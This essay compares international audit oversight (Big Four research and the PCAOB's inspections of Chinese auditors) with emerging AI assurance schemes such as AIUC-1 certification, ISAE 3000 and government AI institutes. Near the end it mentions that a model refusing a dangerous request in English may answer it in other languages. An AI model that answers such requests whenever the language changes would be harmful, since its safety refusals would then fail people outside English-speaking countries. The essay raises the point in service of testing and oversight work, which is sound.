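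Companies in East Asia used the names of big international audit firms to reassure investors. Fan and Wong, in *Do External Auditors Perform a Corporate Governance Role in Emerging Markets?* (2005), studied eight economies in the region. Companies whose ownership structure made it easier for a controlling owner to cheat small shareholders were more likely to hire one of the Big Five, the largest international audit firms before Arthur Andersen collapsed. The pattern was clearest among companies that often issued shares and so had to keep persuading investors.

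Investors hoped for the same standard of audit everywhere, and the global audit networks do share methods and review their members' work. Yet PwC's name was on the audits of both Satyam and Evergrande. A member firm bears only part of the damage it does to the network's name. Suppose a scandal would cost the whole network $500 million in lost business, including $25 million for the local firm. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected cost of staying silent about a problem is $25 million for the network but only $1.25 million for the local firm. The local firm would therefore gain by staying silent to keep a client worth $2 million.

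*The Joint Effect of Investor Protection and Big 4 Audits on Earnings Quality Around the World* (Francis and Wang, 2008) compared 42 countries. Big Four clients reported more reliable earnings where the law protected investors better, but other auditors' clients did not. The Big Four name was therefore worth most in countries that already protected investors well, which are not the ones that most need to borrow credibility. But countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the law made the difference.

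Evidence from within China is more convincing. Ke, Lennox and Xin, in *The Effect of China's Weak Institutional Environment on the Quality of Big 4 Audits* (2015), compared Chinese companies listed only on the mainland with those also listed in Hong Kong, where auditors had more to fear from courts and regulators. The Big Four gave the mainland-only companies less experienced partners and poorer audits. Companies listed in Hong Kong may be easier to audit well, but that wouldn't explain why the Big Four gave them more experienced partners. The Big Four seem to have had the skill to do good audits and to have used it where they had more to lose from mistakes.

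Big Four audits may still be better than those by local firms. Zhang and Balia's estimates for China before 2020 show fewer signs of manipulated profits at Big Four clients than at other companies. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between the clients, since companies with honest accounts have less reason to avoid a famous auditor.

### How American inspectors came to work abroad

The NTIA explains that the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, sets auditing standards and registers, inspects and punishes audit firms, while the SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget. The law applies to any firm, in any country, that audits a company listed on an American exchange.

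The PCAOB began inspecting non-American auditors in 2005, according to Shroff. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and ask the auditors why they accepted particular figures. They report where the auditors gathered too little evidence. If the firm doesn't fix faults in its quality controls within a year, the PCAOB publishes them.

PCAOB inspectors need the host government's permission to inspect auditors abroad, and several governments refused (Song 2012, *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality*). Some objected to foreign officials enforcing American law on their territory, or had secrecy laws that stopped auditors from handing over files. Their refusals gave researchers a comparison group that doesn't exist in the United States, where the PCAOB can inspect every auditor of a listed company.

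### Did the inspections improve audits?

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that didn't. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

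The two groups of auditors looked alike before the inspections began, so the inspected countries probably didn't just have better auditors all along. Fear of inspection alone could explain the extra warnings, but it could hardly explain the more reliable earnings. But something else could have changed in the countries that refused, since a government that keeps out foreign inspectors may also be less strict with auditors in other ways.

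Lamoreaux found that foreign inspection was beneficial in countries both with and without their own audit regulator. A country that has just founded an oversight body may therefore still gain from a foreign inspector, who has more experience and fewer ties to local firms.

Inspections also seem to have helped companies that never listed in America. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied such companies in 55 countries, all with auditors that had registered with the PCAOB because of other clients. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any improvement due to the threat of one. An audit firm that has to retrain staff or repair its quality controls for American clients apparently does better work for the rest too. This resembles Liu and Tong's finding that a Chinese rule for public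 companies made auditors stricter with private ones.

Aobdia and Shroff, in *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (2017), compared inspected and uninspected auditors in the same countries and found that the inspected ones gained 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published their reports. In China in the 1990s, by contrast, the strictest auditors lost business. The difference may be that companies raising money from outsiders want evidence to show them, and an inspection report is harder to fake than a reputation.

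American share prices provide related evidence. If investors trust accounts more, a company's share price should react more when its profits are better or worse than expected. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested this by comparing companies that became subject to the inspection regime at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year. Prices reacted more strongly once the regime applied. Investors' trust can be misplaced, so this result is weaker evidence of audit quality than the studies of foreign auditors.

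### Why China refused, and why it gave in

Chinese officials argued that audit files could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections infringed the country's sovereignty. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept selling shares in New York with reports from auditors the PCAOB couldn't inspect. Their investors got a familiar name on the report without the inspections that American law required.

Investors seem to have cared about the lack of inspections when they noticed it. Carcello, Carver and Neal's unpublished *Market Reaction to the PCAOB's Inability to Conduct Foreign Inspections* (2011) found that share prices fell when the PCAOB disclosed which companies had auditors it could not inspect. But investors were becoming suspicious of Chinese companies around then for other reasons, so the disclosure may not have caused the whole fall.

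Negotiations alone achieved little. A headline linked from Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) shows that in December 2011 people hoped to restart cooperation on audit oversight early the next year, but full access took more than a decade longer.

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December the United States adopted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB can't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. China signed an agreement to allow inspections in August 2022, only 20 months after the law was adopted. The PCAOB said it gained access only because of the leverage Congress had created. The timing supports that claim, although the PCAOB had an interest in praising Congress,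 which gave it the power.

Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* describes the agreement as the most detailed and prescriptive the PCAOB had reached with any foreign jurisdiction. The PCAOB treated its signature as only a start, and would not declare China open until inspectors had tried it out. The Journal of Accountancy lists three conditions that had to hold in practice:

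- The PCAOB alone chose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors saw complete working papers and could keep the information they needed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

In December 2022 the PCAOB decided that China had met all three. The SEC's chair welcomed the decision in a statement published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, but said that access had to continue and Chinese audit firms had to improve.

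### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published its first results in May 2023. Its inspectors examined four audits by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of the eight, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. If 35% of audits were deficient, as in IFIAR's latest international survey, a random sample of eight would include seven or more deficient audits about once in 280 tries. But inspectors deliberately choose difficult audits, so the result doesn't mean that most Chinese audits were deficient. The PCAOB's chair called the rate unacceptable but said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar findings.

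Later that year the PCAOB fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. Caixin reported that the PCAOB penalised three partners of KPMG China in March 2024. The PwC and KPMG firms had used their global names throughout the years when American inspectors could not examine their work.

The arrangement has limits even when it works. Evergrande listed in Hong Kong, so its audits were outside the PCAOB's authority. Fung and colleagues' results suggest that inspections might have made PwC more careful with such clients too, but the worst Evergrande audits came before the 2022 agreement.

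Foreign inspectors can also lose access. In October 2026 PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. It was the first such visit by a head of the PCAOB, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026), which adds that Washington is scrutinising the agreement more closely. If relations break down and access ends, even honest Chinese companies will lose some of their credibility.

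In June, Logothetis also announced plans to overhaul the PCAOB's own inspection programme, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. According to the Journal of Accountancy, future inspections may build on a new standard for audit firms' quality controls, in force from 15 December. Inspectors might then find problems earlier, but if they spend more time on a firm's procedures, they could have less left for its audits. Foreign investors and companies that rely on the inspections have no vote on the change.

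### Accountants offer their name to AI

Accountants think they are well placed to audit AI. PwC told the NTIA that policymakers should treat financial reporting as the "gold standard" for reliable information about companies. In a joint report, the American and Canadian accountants' institutes described the profession as ideally positioned, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. They would all gain from the extra work, and the American profession's record on its own audits is mixed.

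The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced the most prominent product so far in October 2026. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

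The accountants' half is SOC 2, the usual examination of a company's security controls. Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria. The other half, which includes the quarterly tests of AI agents, is AIUC-1, a standard with more than 50 controls that AIUC launched in 2025.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser finds the tests useful but worries about how responsibilities are divided. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance to certified companies. The company that wants the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, and the standard doesn't define "agent". A software company could have its simplest agent certified and sell customers a more capable one.

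Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that a careless certificate would cost them money, because they insure the agents they certify. This is a real incentive that most auditors lack, but its strength depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. If AIUC keeps 10% of a $50 million policy and passes the rest to other insurers, a full payout costs it $5 million, and it may earn more by certifying generously.

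KPMG's relationship with AIUC shows how easily organisations can lend each other credibility. In August 2026 KPMG became the first Big Four firm to get an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own AI systems, after more than 900 technical tests. It also joined the group of companies that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder spoke of a "broader assurance relationship" and said that the trust KPMG had built over 150 years "now extends to AI".

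Those 900 tests are evidence about one KPMG system, but they don't show whether KPMG can audit anyone else's. They are also weaker evidence than they sound. If AIUC split them equally among nine kinds of failure and found no failures, it could be 95% confident only that each kind occurs in less than about 3% of such cases.

An accountant who signs a false SOC 2 report can lose their licence and be unable to do any of their usual work, whereas most AI evaluators have no licence. But SOC 2 covers a company's general controls, and AIUC-1 mainly helps businesses decide which agents to buy. Neither was designed to establish whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

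### A standard without a yardstick

Accountants also have a standard, ISAE 3000, for checking things other than past accounts. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that AI auditors should use it instead of inventing their own rules on independence, evidence and reporting. Brown's company, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for European rules based on the standard.

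ISAE 3000 separates five roles that are often mixed together in AI evaluations. In an audit of a frontier model, the developer could be responsible for the model, a specialist could measure how it behaves, and a regulator could commission the audit. An independent practitioner would judge the evidence, and customers would rely on the conclusion. If one organisation both measures the model and gives the conclusion, the audit is a "direct engagement" under the standard. That label at least lets readers know that nobody else checked the measurements.

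A practitioner giving reasonable assurance concludes that, in their opinion, the claim is right, while one giving limited assurance concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest it is wrong. An AI evaluator who spent a week on a few tests should use the weaker form, and many readers would find that more honest than a long report with no conclusion.

ISAE 3000 also requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The claim "This model is safe" doesn't meet this requirement because nobody has said what would count against it. "This model refuses at least 99% of requests from a defined set" could meet it, provided the set represents what dangerous users actually ask.

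The European Union has already tried the approach on large online platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires them to pay for independent audits. The Commission based the audit method on the assurance standard ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the Big Four could check whether a platform assessed its risks and followed its own policies. But auditors struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because few criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own.

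The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* describes the same gap in America. In it, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" in which a vendor first has to consider its own risks, which then helps determine the criteria. An auditor can follow every paragraph of ISAE 3000 and still measure the wrong thing if the developer has steered the negotiation away from the most dangerous uses.

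### Can governments lend their credibility?

Government institutes have the technical skill that most accountants lack. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, the United States has a counterpart in the Commerce Department, and India announced its own institute in 2025. The British and American institutes have tested frontier models before release. They don't depend on developers' fees, and they can consult officials who know weapons secrets that a private evaluator should never see.

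The institutes still lack the powers the PCAOB demanded in China. They have mostly tested models under voluntary agreements, so they can't insist on choosing which models to examine, reading complete records or questioning staff. A developer that dislikes the results can cooperate less next time. The American institute's parent department also promotes American industry, which makes it awkward for the institute to report bad findings about that industry.

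The European Union has more leverage. Its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models sold in Europe, demand access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most frontier developers are American, so the Commission's position is similar to the PCAOB's when inspecting foreign audit firms. The Chinese case suggests that such powers work when losing access to the market would be worse than allowing inspection.

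Most countries are too small to make that threat alone. If an inspection costs a developer $20 million, including the risk to its secrets, the developer won't accept it to keep $5 million a year of profit in one country. But if ten such countries agreed to rely on one inspector, the developer would have $50 million a year at stake. Alternatively, a country could accept AI audits only from firms that a stronger foreign regulator can inspect, an approach Lamoreaux's results support.

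The borrower should still do some tests itself. A British or American institute will look first for dangers to its own country, and may test mostly in English. A model that reliably refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi or Swahili, and the countries where people speak those languages have the most reason to test for this.
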